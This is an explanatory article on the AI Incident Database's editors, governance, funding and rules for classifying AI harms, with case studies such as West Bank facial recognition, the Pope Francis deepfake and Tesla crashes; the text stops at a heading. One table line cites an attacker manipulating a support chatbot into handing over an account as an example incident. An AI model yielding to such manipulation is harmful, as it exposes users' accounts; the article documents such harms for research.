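# The Editors and Staff of the AI Incident Database

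## Who has edited and run the database since 2020

The AI Incident Database (AIID) is an archive of reported harms and near harms involving AI systems. It opened to the public in November 2020. The Responsible AI Collaborative, a small non-profit with an address in Sacramento, California, runs it. The cases range from a self-driving car that killed a pedestrian to a facial recognition match that led police to arrest an innocent person. By May 2026 the archive held 6,173 reports, which are source documents such as news articles and court filings. At the end of October 2026 the newest incident on its home page was number 1793. Sean McGregor, a machine learning researcher, founded the project. A handful of editors supply the incidents' titles, dates and summaries, and by 2026 most of them came from one editor, Daniel Atherton.

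Anyone can submit a link or a complete report, which an editor then reviews. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) divides the editor's work into two passes. In the first, the editor enters the source as a report and checks that it describes an AI incident, roughly a specific event in which an AI system contributed to harm or near harm. The editor then searches existing records by system, place, company and distinctive phrase. If the event is already in the database, the editor adds the report to its existing record; otherwise, the event gets a new one. In the second pass, the editor writes the new record, which includes a cautious title, a date, a neutral description of about 500 characters, and tags for who built the system, who used it, who was harmed and which product was involved.

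### Before there was a staff

McGregor began the work in late 2018 with a spreadsheet. He recalled in June 2026 on the AI Incident Database's blog that he had help at first from the Partnership on AI, a coalition of technology companies, universities and civil society groups. The database's *About* page credits Jingying Yang and Christine Custis, who worked at the Partnership, with significant contributions to the early stages. Sam Yoon, a contractor to the Partnership, submitted many incidents, as did Roman Lutz, then at Microsoft, Catherine Olsson of Google and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy.

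Zachary Arnold of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank in Washington, helped write the criteria for what counts as an incident. CSET also contributed one of the database's taxonomies, which are sets of labels for searching and comparing incidents. Arnold and four colleagues, Helen Toner, Ingrid Dickinson, Thomas Giallella and Nicolina Demakos, collected a large batch of incidents that the database's *About* page describes as "pending ingestion". An undated older version of the page describes the batch the same way, so either the incidents have been waiting for years or nobody has updated the entry.

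The older version also lists Patrick Hall as the leading contributor of incident reports at the time. Hall was principal scientist at bnh.ai, a Washington law firm specialising in AI. He also sat on the board and later brought in Atherton.

### The founding staff of 2022

On March 29, 2022, the new Collaborative advertised for its first employees. The AI Incident Database's *Join the Responsible AI Collaborative Founding Staff* (2022) reported that funding had grown fivefold and invited applications from web developers and from "programmatic" candidates who knew how organisations deal with AI incidents in practice. The jobs were fully remote, paid market wages, and were open to applicants anywhere who were not subject to US sanctions. The Collaborative asked applicants for a CV and one paragraph on the most annoying element of the database and how they would change it, and asked them to spend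 no more than 15 minutes on the answer.

The call named no donor. Granted AI, a directory of grant-makers, dates a $550,000 grant from the Waking Up Foundation to the same year, and Open Philanthropy recommended $100,000 to maintain the database. Little of this money appears in the Collaborative's own accounts. Cause IQ's *Responsible AI Collaborative* profile, which summarises the non-profit's tax filings, lists zero revenue, zero expenses and no employees for 2023. According to the filing text that Granted AI reproduces, a fiscal sponsor, the Players Philanthropy Fund, reported all the expenses, so the Collaborative's filings don't show what it has spent on editors.

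The staff met for the first time, by video, on July 12, 2022, from California, Rhode Island, Uruguay and Vietnam. Schwartz (2022), in *RAIC Holds First All-Hands Meeting*, listed eight people, some full time and some part time:

- Sean McGregor, founder, editor and product
- Neama Dadkhahnikoo, executive director
- César Varela, Pablo Costa and Clara Youdale, web engineering
- Luna McNulty, user-experience engineering
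- Khoa Lam, database editor
- Janet Schwartz, operations and strategy

Four of the eight built software, and only Lam's job was entirely editing. The first projects were also mostly software, including machine translation of incidents, which was near the top of the list, and language-processing tools to watch for new incidents. McGregor (2022) told subscribers in *AI Incident Database System Updates and Recent Developments* that by December the site accepted submissions in 133 languages, let readers follow individual incidents, and let companies publish responses. It also had a monthly newsletter rounding up newly added incidents.

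Dadkhahnikoo was a longtime volunteer for the project before he became executive director, a role he held while working as a product manager at Google. Cause IQ lists no pay from the Collaborative for him or for McGregor, who was then president.

### Four editors in May 2023

When the database passed its 500th incident, the Collaborative published short interviews with four of its editors. Their answers are the best record of how people came to this work, and each editor came to it differently. *Editor's Story* (Atherton, Lam and colleagues, 2023) gives each person's start date and standing.

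Lam was senior editor and had joined the staff in May 2022, two months before the all-hands meeting. Lam had found the database about two years before the interview and, as a self-described "data vis nerd", built an interactive timeline of its incidents to get to know them. When the database later advertised for an editor, Lam applied.

Schwartz, who had met McGregor years earlier through a mutual friend, joined the staff in June 2022 to work on operations and strategy. By the time of the interviews, the job also included editing. Schwartz had a background in information technology and, by Schwartz's own account, only a layman's understanding of machine learning.

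Kate Perkins, who already worked in responsible AI, started as a volunteer in June 2021 after reading a WIRED article about the database. Perkins wrote to McGregor, began submitting reports straight away and became an editor in November 2022. Perkins explained that complete submissions matter a great deal to a small team, because finding the first date of a harm or the developer of a system takes time, and a contributor who fills in every field has already done part of that research.

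Atherton had been a volunteer since June 2022. He was tracking and classifying incidents with Hall, who suggested coordinating that work with the database. He was still unpaid in May 2023, when Lam and Schwartz were on the staff, but he would soon do most of the editing.

The Collaborative also used the interviews to recruit editors. It told readers that half of the active editors held their positions because they had submitted many good incidents, and that anyone could do the same. That February, McGregor (2023) had promised news in *AI Incident Database Updates* on "expanding the number of people and organizations editing the database", but the list of editors got shorter.

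### How the work changed hands

Bylines on the AI Incident Database's blog give the clearest dates. Schwartz wrote the first roundup in September 2022, and Schwartz and Lam shared the byline from October. Their last joint roundup appeared on July 18, 2023, and covered May and June. The next day, Scott Cambo posted an invitation to submit incident research to a conference. No new posts appeared for almost six months after that.

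Atherton ended the gap in publication on January 9, 2024 with a long article on deepfakes and child safety. Schwartz then resumed the roundup, writing the February and March issues alone. Atherton took over on April 5 and wrote every roundup through August 2026, at first monthly, then mostly every two months, and every three months from November 2025.

Lam's last byline is on the July 2023 roundup. Neither the blog nor the staff listing says when or why Lam left, and Lam may have continued editing without signing articles. The About page now lists Lam among the open source contributors, with the note "Has served as a data editor". Perkins has the same note, and the page describes Schwartz as a former consultant on operations and strategy.

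The executive directors' terms are harder to date. Dadkhahnikoo held the role from July 2022. The About page says Cambo "previously served" in it but gives no years, and Cambo's only post on the blog is the conference notice of July 2023. Cause IQ, whose data run to the 2023 tax year, lists Dadkhahnikoo but not Cambo. McGregor holds the role now.

On February 20, 2024, the Collaborative's board announced a partnership with the Digital Safety Research Institute, part of the non-profit UL Research Institutes. The institute took over development of the code and the Collaborative remained steward of the data, according to both the AI Incident Database's *Researching AI Incidents to Build a Safer Future* (2024) and UL Research Institutes' *DSRI Partners With Responsible AI Collaborative to Research AI Incidents*. All four engineers from the 2022 staff list now appear under the institute on the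 About page. So does McGregor, who had helped start the institute and is listed as a director.

This more or less rescued the software, because an outside body with its own research plans now had a reason to keep it working. It did not help the editing in the same way. The institute offered no editors in its announcement, and after the engineers moved, the Collaborative's side consisted of a board, an executive director and a lead editor.

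### The lead editor

Atherton's training is in literature. IAPP's *Daniel Atherton* profile, from the privacy professionals' association, describes him as a doctoral candidate in English at George Washington University and an adjunct lecturer at Georgetown. He has since finished the doctorate and teaches in Georgetown's English department. His biography on the About page mentions an interest in classification and in how genre and narrative frame events. That interest is relevant to the job, because editors spend much of their day deciding what kind of thing a news story describes and retelling it in a paragraph without adopting the reporter's slant. He also led the writing of a glossary of more than 500 terms for trustworthy AI, developed with the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

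By 2026 Atherton was nearly the only editor. In *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, a talk at a NIST workshop on May 14, McGregor (2026) thanked the "AIID Editing Team" and named only Atherton. The About page lists two incident editors, Atherton and McGregor, who also signed the October 2026 edition of the editor's guide. Both descriptions may be accurate if McGregor edits occasionally. His slides suggest that he does not count himself as part of the regular team.

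The public leaderboard of submissions supports the same conclusion. The figures below come from the AI Incident Database's home page in late July 2025 and its About page a year later.

| | Late July 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Atherton, new incidents | 533 | 902 |
| Atherton, reports in all | 2,618 | 3,336 |
| Lam, new incidents | 93 | 93 |
| Lam, reports in all | 456 | 417 |

Atherton added 369 new incidents in the year, about one a day. Lam added none, so Lam had at least stopped submitting new cases by the summer of 2025. The totals need some care because Lam's overall count fell by 39. A running tally cannot fall, so the database must sometimes recount or reassign reports.

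The leaderboard also counts submissions rather than editorial decisions, so editors get no credit in it for working on other people's submissions. Atherton now finds hundreds of cases a year and is also the main editor deciding whether a case qualifies, what it covers and how to word it. When four or five people shared the editing, another editor could routinely check a doubtful case. Now that there is one regular editor, a second opinion depends on McGregor, the board, or readers who write in.

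### The board

The Collaborative's board has three voting members, Hall, Heather Frase and Kristian Hammond. Hall now teaches responsible machine learning at the George Washington University School of Business. Frase heads Veraitech and advises Virginia Tech's National Security Institute on testing AI. Hammond, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, founded the Center for Advancing Safety of Machine Intelligence there with funding from Underwriters Laboratories, a safety-testing organisation. The research arm of Underwriters Laboratories includes the institute that maintains the database's code.

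McGregor and Toner are emeritus members, an honour that carries no governance position, so McGregor has no vote on the board even though he manages the organisation day to day.

The older version of the About page lists a different board, on which Toner, Hall and McGregor voted, and Dadkhahnikoo and Kit Harris, of the grant adviser Longview Philanthropy, attended without a vote. The Collaborative has not dated the change, but the new board most likely took over between mid-2022 and early 2025. The older page already calls Dadkhahnikoo executive director, so the earlier board was sitting in about July 2022 or later. A Japanese translation of a later version of the page, titled *約*, lists the present board and describes Frase as a senior fellow at CSET. She had left CSET for Veraitech by the time of *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, a 2025 paper by Paeth,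 Atherton and colleagues that gives the Collaborative as an affiliation for both her and Atherton. The partnership announcement of February 2024 names Hammond's centre as one of the Collaborative's member organisations, which would fit a change before then but does not prove it.

The biographies on the About page have small errors and omissions, so they are worth checking against other sources. In July 2026 the page still listed Toner as CSET's director of strategy and a member of OpenAI's board. CSET made her interim executive director on September 2, 2025, and Georgetown University's *Helen Toner* profile now omits the word "interim". Wikipedia's *Helen Toner* entry lists her as a former OpenAI board member. McGregor's biography on the About page mentions an unnamed "stealth" non-profit, which MIT's *Sean McGregor* biography identifies as averi.org.

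### Paying for the work

In January 2026 the Collaborative asked the public for money because traffic had outgrown the free capacity of its servers. In November 2025 alone, users and perhaps automated agents downloaded as much data as nearly 80,000 copies of the complete database. *Funding the AIID* (McGregor, 2026) lists five uses for contributions. The first is editorial work, which means taking in and labelling new incidents and reports, and the second is hosting. The list also includes maintaining the code, whose development the institute had taken over two years earlier.

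The appeal gave no fundraising target and did not mention hiring another editor. McGregor doubted that philanthropy suits the upkeep of an existing project and looked instead to companies that sell governance, risk and compliance services, many of which already use the data. A one-year trial, led by the firm Trustible, would give a limited number of sponsors early access to incident data and "direct input into the development of the database". The appeal does not define that input. Requests for features or data formats need not affect the records, but if sponsors could also influence which kinds of incident get attention first, firms that sell protection against AI incidents would help set Atherton's priorities.

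## How the editors decide what counts as an incident

By the autumn of 2022, the database's review queue had filled with reports that editors could not accept but did not want to discard. The reports described AI systems that looked dangerous but did not identify a specific occasion when someone was harmed. McGregor, the MIT researcher Kevin Paeth, and Lam proposed a way to handle them in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (2022).

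In a blog post under the same title that December, McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) gave three examples of reports stuck in the review queue. Chinese developers had built an AI "prosecutor" that could reportedly press charges with 97% accuracy, but no harm had happened yet. An article on deepfakes and online relationships described no specific case. Researchers had fooled machine learning systems by slightly altering street signs, but nobody had exploited the weakness.

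### Incidents, issues and variants

The database defined an incident as "an alleged harm or near harm event where an AI system is implicated", and none of the three stories contained such an event. McGregor had wanted to emphasize events from the start. In his slides for the NIST workshop of May 2026, he reviewed the words he could have used in 2018. "Accidents", "failures" and "malfunctions" leave out intentional harm, while "vulnerabilities", "threats" and "hazards" are "not event-y". "Incident" covered malice as well as error and still required that something had happened.

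The 2022 paper kept this definition and added a second category, the AI issue, an alleged harm by an AI system that "has yet to occur ...". For repeated events, it added the variant, an incident that has the same causes as a known one, produces similar harms and involves the same AI system.

The editors based their argument for a second tier, the AI issue, on a distinction from computer security. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures programme, a public catalogue of software flaws, separates a weakness from the event that may follow from it. A known flaw in web server code is a vulnerability, and if a server then leaks private data, that is an exposure. An exposure gives other companies a reason to fix the flaw, but they should not have to wait for one. An AI issue would likewise warn a system's users that an incident was likely unless they acted. A database that accepted only incidents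 would miss these early warnings.

In United States aviation, operators must always report accidents, which involve death, injury or serious damage, but can usually choose whether to report lesser incidents. McGregor and colleagues expected AI regulators to make a similar distinction and to draw the line differently from country to country, which a two-tier database could accommodate. They also saw an incentive for companies to report early. If a country penalised firms for not disclosing incidents, a firm unsure what it had found could first report an issue, perhaps in return for a waiver of the penalty, and leave the classification until later.

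Variants were a way to save labour. Every new incident takes an editor's time and leads to further classification work, and a text or image generator can cause much the same harm thousands of times. Editors would group the repeats under the first case. The database had just over 400 incidents by December, more than double the number a year earlier, and the authors expected the curve of incident numbers to "soon become vertical" as companies released generative models. They hoped the variants would also serve as test data, since each would record the circumstances in which a system had done harm.

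Grouping the repeats made them harder to cite, because only the first incident had a number and a permanent web address. The authors therefore proposed an identifier of the form NAMESPACE:INCIDENT#.VARIANT#, where the namespace is the body that assigned the number. For example, AIID:50.3 would be variant 3 of this database's incident 50. A plain number would still refer to the original incident, and a country that opened its own database could use its own prefix to avoid duplicate identifiers.

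Even with all this, an editor still has to decide whether a harm has happened. The paper tests its scheme on a case where the dispute was entirely about that question.

### The checkpoint reports

The database had received at least nine reports about Israeli security forces using facial recognition on Palestinians at checkpoints. The editors held the reports back until someone could document that the software had misidentified a Palestinian. That error would be a clear event, and the editors could then attach all the waiting reports to a new incident.

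McGregor, Paeth and Lam also set out a rival view, that the system's existence already affects Palestinians' rights to privacy and non-discrimination. If that is right, misidentification is the wrong test for an incident, because a system that recognised everybody correctly would be better at tracking them.

This reading raised a problem with another of the database's requirements, that the incident would not have occurred without the AI system. Palestinians might also argue that removing the cameras would not end the harms imposed by the people who run the checkpoint. In that case, the AI might not have caused the harm in the sense the database requires.

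With the new categories, the editors could publish the nine reports as issues straight away, before any misidentification was confirmed. The first confirmed misidentification would become an incident, and each later one would be a variant of it, because the system, the technical failing and the harmed population would be the same.

But an issue label implies that the harm is still to come, and a critic of the checkpoints would say it has already happened. The label also fit poorly with how McGregor and colleagues said they made decisions. They wrote in the December post that in most cases the choice depends on whether someone alleges that the event meets the stricter definition. Anyone who called the surveillance itself a violation was alleging a harm that had already happened.

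The editors seem to have accepted this soon afterwards. *Incident 368*, which Lam edited, gathers ten news reports about Israeli facial recognition in the West Bank. Most concern Blue Wolf, a smartphone app that the army used to monitor Palestinians, but the earliest, from 2019, is about checkpoints. The record lists Palestinians living in the West Bank as the harmed party, and its description mentions only monitoring, not misidentification. The page does not identify its sources as the nine in the paper, though some of them are probably the same. It also has no creation date, but its number suggests that it was created in late 2022, when the count of incidents was climbing from the 300s into the 400s.

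### The test in the 2026 guide

Editors now decide such cases under Version 2 of Atherton and McGregor's guide, from October 2026, which expands an earlier public guide. It is the working standard, and Atherton and McGregor expect to revise it as the database, the law or editorial practice changes. They disclose that they used generative AI for research, organisation, drafting, revision and consistency checks, and they take responsibility for the result. They warn editors not to trust AI-generated summaries, quotations or dates without opening the source.

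An editor has five questions to answer about a submission:

1. Is there a specific event, or a series of events that someone can trace?
2. Can the editor identify an AI system, even if the exact model is unknown?
3. Did that system help to cause the harm?
4. Was there harm or credible near harm, beyond ordinary inconvenience?
5. Does at least one source support the essential facts, so that the editor can express any doubt without speculating?

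Editors use a but-for test to judge causation. They ask whether the specific harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. If so, the event is not an AI incident. The AI need not be the only or main cause, and it need not malfunction. A fraud committed with a cloned voice counts even though the cloning tool worked as its makers intended. If a company collects staff data for an AI programme and then leaks it through badly set access controls, the leak is outside the scope because AI was only the purpose of the collection. Editors need the leeway that "probably" allows because, as Paeth and colleagues noted, it is not always possible to know what would have happened otherwise.

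In a case Lam picked out in 2023, a New York detective had a blurry image of a suspect that produced no useful facial recognition matches. The detective thought the man resembled the actor Woody Harrelson and searched with Harrelson's face instead, which led to an arrest and, in Lam's account, the accusation of an innocent person. The case interested Lam because the usual precautions against over-trusting a machine don't cover a user who knows the tool's limits and works around them. It still passes the but-for test because the accusation resulted from the search.

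Atherton and McGregor also list presumptive exclusions. These include forecasts, general criticism of a product, model errors that stay inside testing, demonstrations of an attack that harm nobody, routine downtime, and broad claims with no identifiable events behind them. A source of this kind can still qualify if it documents a concrete event that passes the causal and harm tests. The guide's examples make the line easier to see in pairs:

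| Usually an incident | Usually not an incident |
|---|---|
| A lawyer files a brief containing a fabricated citation | Someone catches the citation in a private draft |
| A false AI-generated video of a candidate circulates and prompts an official complaint | A satire account posts an obvious parody and labels it as AI-generated |
| An attacker manipulates a support chatbot into handing over an account | A paper shows that a class of models is open to a theoretical attack |
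| A service outage interrupts emergency care | Thousands of users report that a chatbot is down |

A fabricated citation can qualify as an incident once a lawyer files it, even if the wording is the same as in the draft and the lawyer later corrects it, because a court and the other side have to deal with it. For an outage, too, the editor needs a consequence that "matters beyond the bare fact of malfunction", even when thousands of complaints prove that the failure was widespread.

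### Near harm

An event that injures nobody can still be an incident. The guide's rule for near harm requires that the AI system helped start a chain of events that could readily have caused harm, and that something outside the system stopped that chain. For example, an event is near harm if a robot behaves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power. The event usually doesn't qualify if the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, because a built-in safeguard contained the problem. A bank employee stopping the victim of a voice-cloning scam from sending money also counts as outside intervention, if a source documents it.

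This keeps the archive from filling up with cases where safety features worked, but it also leaves out useful information, such as the fact that a robot has to shut itself down every week. The AI Incident Database's *Defining an “AI Incident”* explains that in aviation, an incident is any case in which the risk of an accident rises substantially, such as a small cockpit fire that is quickly put out. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) likewise uses a broader working definition of a near miss, as an event that could have resulted in harm but did not, which would seem to include the robot that stops itself.

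People who work with the machine are also hard to classify. Atherton and McGregor define an AI system broadly enough to include its human operators, but whatever prevents the harm has to be independent of the system. A passing worker is clearly independent, but a safety driver whose job is to take over from a self-driving car could be counted either way.

Annotators have found the category of near harm hard to apply to news reports. An early set of labels on the AI Incident Database's site marks 41 of 100 incidents as having caused harm, 15 as near misses and 44 as unclear.

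### Would the checkpoint reports qualify now?

The definitions changed slightly between 2022 and 2026. An incident now involves harm or near harm to "people, property, or the environment", and an issue can be a potential near harm as well as a potential harm. Paeth and colleagues already quoted both wordings in September 2024. They also planned to align "issues" with "hazards", the term used by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, but Version 2 keeps the old name.

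Under the variant rule, causes no longer have to be the same, only "substantially similar". Editors may also open a separate incident when grouping would hide differences between the people, places or institutions involved.

The guide's explanation of harm matters more for the checkpoint reports. Atherton and McGregor count interference with civil liberties as real-world harm, alongside injury, financial loss and damage to reputation. Version 2 adds privacy to the interests that editors can tag as harmed. An editor applying this explanation would very likely accept the reports even if no one had been misidentified.

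For surveillance claims, the guide directs editors to look for a bounded deployment with decisions or transactions that someone can trace, so the existence of a camera would not be enough. The evidence of such deployments is fairly good. One report attached to Incident 368 describes soldiers forcing Palestinians to have their pictures taken for Blue Wolf. Amnesty International (2023) revealed another system, Red Wolf, at checkpoints in Hebron. Amnesty says it scans Palestinians' faces and adds them to surveillance databases without their consent.

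Whether the AI caused the harm depends on which harm the editor names. If the harm is the restriction on movement, the AI probably fails the but-for test, because soldiers can stop and delay people without facial recognition. But the automatic scanning and storing of faces could hardly happen in the same way without the software, so the objection in the 2022 paper applies only to the first description. A report that said only that the army had bought such a system would still be classed as an issue rather than an incident.

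### The Pope's jacket and the case against judgment

Choosing which harm to name takes judgment. In the interviews by Atherton and colleagues, Lam said the most important challenge in editing was deciding whether something is an incident at all. Lam found the cases that "resist fitting into our neatly defined box" humbling and inspiring, and saw them as a reminder that people shape both incidents and AI systems, which reflect "our perspectives, values, and biases".

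In March 2023, Pablo Xavier used an image generator to make a joke picture of Pope Francis in a Balenciaga puffer jacket, and thousands of people took it for a photograph. The Mozilla Foundation, which funded the Responsible AI Collaborative that year, reports that the database's staff and volunteers debated whether satire like this could count as AI harm. McGregor told the foundation that the volume of deepfakes and other generative AI cases was forcing the team to change its editing processes quickly.

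The AI Incident Database recorded the picture as *Incident 510*. The entry, edited by Atherton, lists Francis as the harmed party and Eliot Higgins as the person who deployed the image generator. Naming Higgins conflicts with Mozilla's account and looks like a mistake.

This would be a borderline case under version 2, which has editors leave out clearly labelled satire unless there is evidence of deception or harm. Snopes traced the picture to a Reddit forum for users of the image generator Midjourney, where visitors would expect to see AI images. Full Fact's *Viral pictures of Pope Francis wearing puffer jacket are AI-generated* found that many of the posts sharing such pictures made clear that they were not real, while others did not. Deception is therefore easy to show for at least some copies. It is harder to show how the picture harmed Francis. The best evidence is that in January 2024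 he acknowledged that he had been the victim of a deepfake and warned of AI's "perverse" dangers. If he had treated it as a joke, an editor could reasonably have left the picture out.

Even if each of these decisions is defensible, the archive's totals can be hard to interpret. If inclusion depends on an editor's sense of what matters, a rise in incidents could reflect a change in the world or in the editing. Comparisons between sectors also depend on how harm is defined. CSET designed the framework behind its taxonomy so that users could define harm to suit their own analysis. Its own definition requires that an entity experienced a harm event or issue directly linked to the behaviour of an AI system. In the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts*, applying that definition cuts the incidents in arts and entertainment from 35 to 19 and those in education from 15 to 6, but those in law enforcement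 only from 16 to 14.

The threshold also appears to have changed. In the 2023 interviews, Schwartz described issue reports as "pre-incidents" and gave the example of a security firm's test of password-cracking software. Schwartz also mentioned two journalists who had used AI copies of their own voices to get into their own accounts, one at a bank and one with Centrelink, the Australian benefits service. Both cases had been filed as incidents, though they look like demonstrations with no victim, which Version 2 excludes by default. Editors apply the new guide to new work and leave older records to planned clean-ups, so the database can contain cases admitted under different criteria.

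Atherton and McGregor call their rules defaults, which editors may set aside if strict application would make a record less accurate, harder to understand or unfair to the evidence. Exceptions should be narrow, and editors should briefly note any that affect a record's date or boundary, the attribution of responsibility, the naming of a harmed person or the merging of tags. If it is unclear whether a report describes a new event, the editor should keep the report and ask for a review.

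The editors have good reason to keep this flexibility. A threshold based on the number of people affected would admit every large outage, and one based on physical injury would exclude the checkpoint cameras. The notes can also show later readers why an editor drew a record's boundaries in a particular place. They are much less useful for checking what the editors left out, because a rejected report has no incident record to attach a note to. To check whether the threshold had gradually changed, a researcher would need the rejected reports as well as the accepted ones.

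## How the editors record cases with unclear dates, causes or limits

After an editor accepts an event, its record needs a single date, a boundary and a short account of what the AI did, but the sources often don't supply them. Paeth and colleagues examined these cases in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents*, which they posted in 2024 and published in April 2025 in the proceedings of AAAI, a large AI conference. They reviewed a collection of more than 750 incidents, looked for those that were hard to handle under the database's editing rules, and sorted the difficulties into four overlapping groups: unclear timing, repeated events, harm spread across society, and facts that cannot be known.

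The paper is a qualitative review by insiders. Atherton edits the records, and Nikiforos Pittaras, McGregor and Frase had each helped write one of the two taxonomies that the paper examines. They had handled the awkward cases themselves but did not count how many incidents had each problem, so readers cannot tell from the paper how common such problems are. Atherton and McGregor's 2026 guide has rules for most of these kinds of cases.

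### When a harm has no clear start

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud, in part because an algorithm treated a second nationality as a risk factor. Paeth and colleagues found it unclear when the faulty part of the system came into use. It is also unclear when the incident ended, because many children went into foster care and the financial burden on families was severe. An editor could also treat the scandal as one incident or as thousands, one for each family.

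Atherton and McGregor give editors an order of preference for the date:

1. The day the harmful event happened
2. The day harm first occurred, if the episode was a long one
3. The earliest identifiable event in a connected series
4. The date of a lawsuit, complaint, recall or investigation
5. The first public report of the harm
6. The publication date of the source that the editor used to open the record

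Editors may use the fourth option only when they cannot establish the underlying date, and they should explain its use in a note. If a class action reveals a harm that began years earlier, the date the harm began takes priority.

*Incident 101*, the AI Incident Database's record of the Dutch scandal, is dated September 1, 2018, with no note explaining why. But in the attached reports, Vice dates the first wrongful accusations to 2013, and Politico describes a student whom the tax authority ordered in 2012 to repay several years of childcare allowance. Under the new order the date should probably move back five or six years, though an editor would first have to check that the algorithm played a part in the earliest cases. The record needs other corrections too. It lists the developer as "Unknown", a placeholder the guide discourages, and two of its six reports are about a separate welfare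 algorithm in Rotterdam.

Sometimes no source gives a start date. In the AI Incident Database record for Portal Kombat, a pro-Russian disinformation network, the editor used the date of Russia's invasion of Ukraine and called it a "reasonable approximation" in a note. The guess is sensible and the editor discloses it, but a researcher who sorts incidents by date may never open the note.

### One record or many

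A system in everyday use can fail in much the same way many times, and the AI Incident Database has recorded Tesla crashes both individually and as a group. *Incident 434* covers a single pile-up in San Francisco on November 24, 2022, which involved eight cars and left nine people with minor injuries. *Incident 711* covers hundreds of crashes and more than a dozen deaths. Its date, April 26, 2024, comes from news that the US road safety regulator had opened an investigation into whether Tesla's recall of two million cars had worked.

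Paeth and colleagues attribute the difference to reports and investigations, which often group crashes together without the technical details an editor would need to separate them. The variant category, for near-identical repeats of a known incident, is little help when nobody can tell the repeats apart. As a result, the pile-up and the dozen deaths each count as one record.

Under the 2026 guide, an investigation is normally a response to an incident, not an incident itself. An editor would now look for the crashes behind it and use the regulator's date only if that search failed.

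Disinformation campaigns are harder to divide into separate incidents because they are ongoing and change as they spread. One of the paper's examples is *Incident 585*, in which firms linked to the Kremlin allegedly used generative AI to spread disinformation in Latin America. Journalists tend to combine single episodes into one long story, so editors lack the details they need for separate records.

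Atherton and McGregor now allow separate records for a campaign and an event within it. The campaign can have its own record if it is an operation with clear limits, and the event can have one if it has, for example, a date, victim or consequence that would be useful to search for separately. The same report may support both records, which the editor links as related incidents. Editors should not open a new record for every post or image.

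The database already worked this way in some cases. In the summer of 2024, a deepfake video falsely suggested that Olena Zelenska, the wife of Ukraine's president, had bought a luxury car. The database's *Incident 755* covers only the video, and its note refers readers to two wider records. One is about John Mark Dougan, a former Florida sheriff's deputy with asylum in Russia. According to the database, he used tools such as ChatGPT to create more than 160 fake news sites. The Dougan record has 36 reports and *Incident 755* has five, so someone looking for the Zelenska story can find it without reading the whole Dougan record. This causes some double counting, since the same harm can appear in both records.

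### Harm to a whole society

Some harms show up only in statistics. In *Election Fraud, YouTube, and Public Perception of the Legitimacy of President Biden*, Bisbee, Brown and colleagues (2022) studied what YouTube recommended to 361 American users around the 2020 presidential election. Each participant logged in, started from a randomly assigned video and moved through 20 videos by always clicking the recommendation in the same position, such as the second. A browser extension saved the recommendations. Because participants did not choose what to click, their tastes during the test could not explain differences in the recommendations.

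YouTube recommended more videos about election fraud to the participants who most doubted the result than to the least sceptical. The difference was small in absolute terms, at eight videos out of about 410 recommendations per participant. Bisbee and colleagues had no reason to believe that any participant later joined the January 6, 2021, rally that led to the attack on the Capitol.

Paeth and colleagues used this case to ask what a database should do when an AI system seems to have harmed society but no particular person. They thought it unclear whether the recommendations had directly harmed the viewers, but argued that the danger to society was considerable if polarising political discourse is itself a harm. They wrote that the database "opts to take this broader perspective and index such incidents".

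Atherton and McGregor also worked on the paper, but their 2026 guide is narrower. They say that a study should be filed as an issue if it reports a pattern without identifying particular events. Claims about biased ranking or pricing, like claims about surveillance, must involve a bounded deployment and traceable decisions.

The YouTube case would probably fail this test today. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 348*, which Lam edited, is still filed as an incident and names "YouTube users skeptical of US election results" as the harmed party. All three of its reports concern the same study. An editor could defend the record by arguing that the events are traceable in a sense, since the study covered a fixed period and saved every recommendation. But there is no documented consequence for anyone.

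Version 2 still allows editors to record harm to society. They can tag an institution or "epistemic integrity", meaning people's ability to know and verify things, as the harmed party, provided there is a bounded episode. The Dutch scandal qualifies because the tax authority made a decision about each family. A recommendation system that slightly shifts millions of people's views might never produce such an episode. The narrower rule makes the incident collection more consistent, but the incident counts no longer include a kind of harm that Paeth and colleagues considered among the most pressing to identify.

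### Facts that nobody can establish

Editors work mostly from news stories and public documents, so they rarely see how a system was configured or how many people it affected. Paeth and colleagues point out that the company that sold the system may not know either. Its logs may be incomplete or destroyed, and a customer may have altered the system after buying it. A law requiring companies to report incidents would therefore still leave gaps.

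The AI's part in causing the harm is often the hardest fact to establish. In the San Francisco pile-up, the driver told police that Tesla's self-driving software had braked unexpectedly. Federal data later showed that driver-assistance software had been on within 30 seconds of the crash, according to a CNN story attached to the AI Incident Database record. This makes the driver's account more plausible but does not prove that the software applied the brakes, so the record reasonably still presents the cause as the driver's allegation.

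The paper concedes that the database's core editing method "does not explicitly address such uncertainty". At the time, its authors left the job to the taxonomies, one of which marks each technical cause as known or only potential. Atherton and McGregor now address it through the wording of titles and descriptions:

| What the sources support | What the editor writes |
|---|---|
| An allegation or a pending lawsuit | "Allegedly", "reportedly" or "purportedly" |
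| A company admits the event but not wider wrongdoing | The event as fact, with caution about disputed causes or harm |
| A court or regulator formally finds a violation | The finding as fact, naming the body if useful |
| A settlement with no admission | The underlying wrongdoing as alleged |
| A dispute over whether a video is AI-generated | Who made the judgment |

If later reporting undermines the claim that AI was involved, for example by showing that a forensic report was forged, the editor should revise the record and may have to reclassify it or remove it from the incident collection.

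Editors must not guess who built a system. A picture's visual style or a chatbot's popularity is no evidence that a particular company made it. If the source supports only a general description, the editor enters a class such as "generative AI developers". If even that is uncertain, the editor leaves the field empty.

The Zelenska record shows how these habits have developed. An earlier copy of the AI Incident Database entry described "a deepfake video" that "circulated widely online" and attributed it to "Unknown deepfake creators". The current version describes a "purported" deepfake that "reportedly circulated" and replaces the unknown creators with general classes of developer. The new tags are better, but the extra caution is harder to justify because CNN and CBS News had both identified the video as a deepfake, and CBS had found that it had been viewed millions of times. If editors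 add "reportedly" to well-supported facts as well as weak claims, readers can't use the word to tell them apart, and the guide has no separate confidence rating.

### One record from start to finish

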